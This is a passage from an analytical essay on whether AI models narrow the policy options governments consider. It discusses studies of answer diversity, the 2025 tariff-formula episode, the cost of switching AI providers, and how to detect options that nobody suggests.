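The other experiment tests the models. Researchers give several models the same policy brief many times, group the answers by content and count the distinct options. They then compare these options with those in papers that people wrote without AI.

The number of times a model is asked the same question affects how many options it appears to offer. If it mentions a tax on empty homes in 1 percent of its answers, the tax will almost certainly appear in a set of 500 answers, but has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a set of ten. Counting the options in all 500 would therefore include one that most ministries would never see.

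Researchers also have to decide what counts as a different answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and sorted them by content. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent, but the models also used 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier.

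These answers look varied by a simple count but uniform by the share of rivers, so Schaeffer and colleagues also report an effective number. This is the number of equally common answers that would give the same variety. If a model recommends a cash allowance in 85 percent of its answers and each of three other policies in 5 percent, it has suggested four policies, but the effective number is 1.8.

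They also found that similar wording is a poor sign of similar ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of their similarity was real. But that study collected no answers from people, so it could not show that the models' answers were less varied than people's.

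The way people ask also affects variety. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered prompts such as a request for a story about a well-known chemist. Ten answers contained an average of only 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Each of three ways of asking for more variety produced more names from every model. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of claims in models' answers was generally increasing over time but was still lower than in web search results.

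The study closest to policy advice uses American rulemaking, in which agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked five models how 558 proposed rules should change and compared their answers with 43,371 points from real comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point in the comments, and the models made 27 to 40 percent of the points that people made. When the researchers told models to answer as labor unions, companies and other groups, the share of people's points that the models made rose to as much as 60 percent, mainly because most models then made several times as many points.

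The models also opposed proposals outright in only 5.1 percent of their points, compared with 30.4 percent of people's points. An agency that consulted only these models would seldom have heard that it should abandon a rule. Arguments about values made up 26.6 percent of people's points but 4.5 percent of those from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model.

The models also added new arguments. Between 55 and 63 percent of their points addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made an argument that none of them had, and some of those arguments may have been useful. The models were responding to rules that an agency had already drafted, so the study doesn't show which options they would have suggested at the start. Some recent comments may have been written by AI, and comparing the models only with comments from before ChatGPT would avoid that problem.

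A longer list of policy options doesn't necessarily give a ministry more to choose from. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared two models' recommendations on Chinese social security with those of human researchers. DeepSeek-R1's were typically more expensive and harder to carry out, while GPT-4o's were vaguer and had less effect. A ministry might reject most of them before estimating what they would cost.

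Researchers should also vary the brief, because models may give the same advice regardless of it. Levina (2026) describes thousands of simulated business decisions in which leading models almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the circumstances. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives an example in which Grok 4.6 rejected large-scale cancellation of student debt just as strongly when the user leaned toward it as when the user leaned against it.

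The results can go out of date quickly because they may not apply to the next generation of models. Peter and colleagues found that post-training made openly available models less likely to suggest nuclear energy as a climate solution, but newer commercial models suggested it much more often.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

In April 2025, people suspected that the American government had taken a major policy from a chatbot. President Trump had announced tariffs based on each country's trade with the United States. If Americans bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit was 60 percent of imports and the tariff was half of that, or 30 percent. The official formula also contained two Greek letters, but Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that the government had set them to 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so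 don't affect the tariff.

Social media users found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested a version of this formula when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits. The technology site The Verge got similar results, according to Fortune (2025).

These tests suggest that four companies' models gave similar advice, but not that anyone in the White House asked for it. People ran the tests after the announcement and knew what they were looking for. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports that one user told ChatGPT to set a minimum of 10 percent, which matched the tariff plan. ChatGPT also warned that the method ignored much of how trade works. The technology site Gizmodo notes that chatbots imitate text that appears often online, so the models and the White House could have drawn on the same source.

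The formula also has a plausible human source. The Washington Post found striking similarities between it and a method that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term, before ChatGPT existed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports that Navarro had urged either a flat 25 percent tariff or a formula based on trade deficits. According to a 2026 book by the reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together using rough calculations (Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*). Officials gave conflicting accounts at the time. The think tank AEI notes that the White House first credited its Council of Economic Advisers, whose chairman then said somebody else in the administration had suggested the formula. An aide could still have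 consulted a chatbot.

A match is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely without AI. Suppose a White House that used a chatbot would have chosen this formula 90 percent of the time, and one that relied on Navarro alone would have chosen it 60 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance that it used a chatbot from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

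Even proof that the formula came from a chatbot would not show that policy choice had narrowed, because aides from several agencies had spent weeks developing options, many of them more sophisticated than the one Trump picked.

### The cost of leaving a provider

An exit test estimates how long a government would need to leave its AI provider, how much it would spend and what service it would lose. The Pentagon, for example, allowed six months to replace Anthropic and needed about seven. Repeating the estimate every few years would show whether a government was becoming easier or harder to pressure, without requiring a comparison with other countries.

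Suppose a levy on AI companies would raise $100 million, and the finance minister thinks there is a one-in-ten chance it would make the country's AI provider leave. Each month without the provider's services would cost the public $30 million.

| Year | Months to replace the provider | Cost of switching | Cost of lost service | Total | One-tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | $100 million | $180 million | $280 million | $28 million |
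| 2029 | 12 | $200 million | $360 million | $560 million | $56 million |
| 2032 | 30 | $300 million | $900 million | $1,200 million | $120 million |

The last column is the expected loss from introducing the levy. By 2032 that loss exceeds what the levy would raise, so a minister who weighed only these amounts would drop the idea. Researchers could then check whether the levy disappeared from option papers around that time, and whether it returned if a new contract made switching cheaper. The exit test alone measures the pressure on the government but not its response.

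Staff who like the current provider may exaggerate the difficulty of leaving, while a department that wants to look prepared may understate it. Moving one office to a backup provider for a week each year would give a more reliable estimate. Researchers would need a separate estimate of how long it would take to manage without any AI. A government might be able to switch between two American companies in a month but need ten years to rebuild the staff required to work without either. The ten-year figure would matter more if the government feared American export controls.

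### Options that nobody thinks of

The main objection to evidence from a single decision is that it can reveal a missing option only if somebody thought of that option. If officials never think of an empty-homes tax because the models leave it out, nobody writes a memo rejecting it, and officials can truthfully tell an interviewer that they dropped nothing. They may even feel that AI has given them more ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike.

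Memos and interviews therefore can't detect this kind of loss. The survey of officials partly avoids the problem because researchers supply the option, but it tests whether officials would reject it, not whether they would have thought of it. Exit tests don't depend on anyone's ideas, but they can't reveal missing ideas either.

The objection is weakest against a comparison of models' answers with option papers that people wrote before AI or without using it, because that baseline doesn't depend on what today's officials can imagine. Adding the ministry's current papers to the comparison would show which omissions the ministry shares with the models.

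| Option for lowering rents | Papers from 2015 | Models' answers in 2030 | Ministry's papers in 2030 | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-homes tax | Yes | No | No | Officials start from the models' lists |
| Rent cap | Yes | Yes | No | Officials saw the option and rejected it |
| Public building program | Yes | No | Yes | Officials still think of options that models omit |
| Factory-built homes | No | Yes | Yes | Models suggested a new option |

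The empty-homes tax might also be missing because it failed somewhere in the meantime, and both models and officials learned from that. Researchers could test this by describing the tax to officials. If most of them said it deserved costing and could not remember anyone suggesting it, the tax was probably missing because nobody at the ministry had thought of it, rather than because the ministry was unwilling to pursue it.

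AI models that imitate people would be a poor substitute for real people in this comparison. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that even the most varied set of metaphors from models simulating people was less varied than the least varied set from people who had used AI for ideas.

Old papers also can't reveal options that became possible only later. If a new building method made some housing policy affordable in 2035, no paper from 2015 would mention it. If the policy was also missing from the models' answers, and the officials who used them didn't think of it, researchers could learn of it only from people who had worked on the problem without AI.
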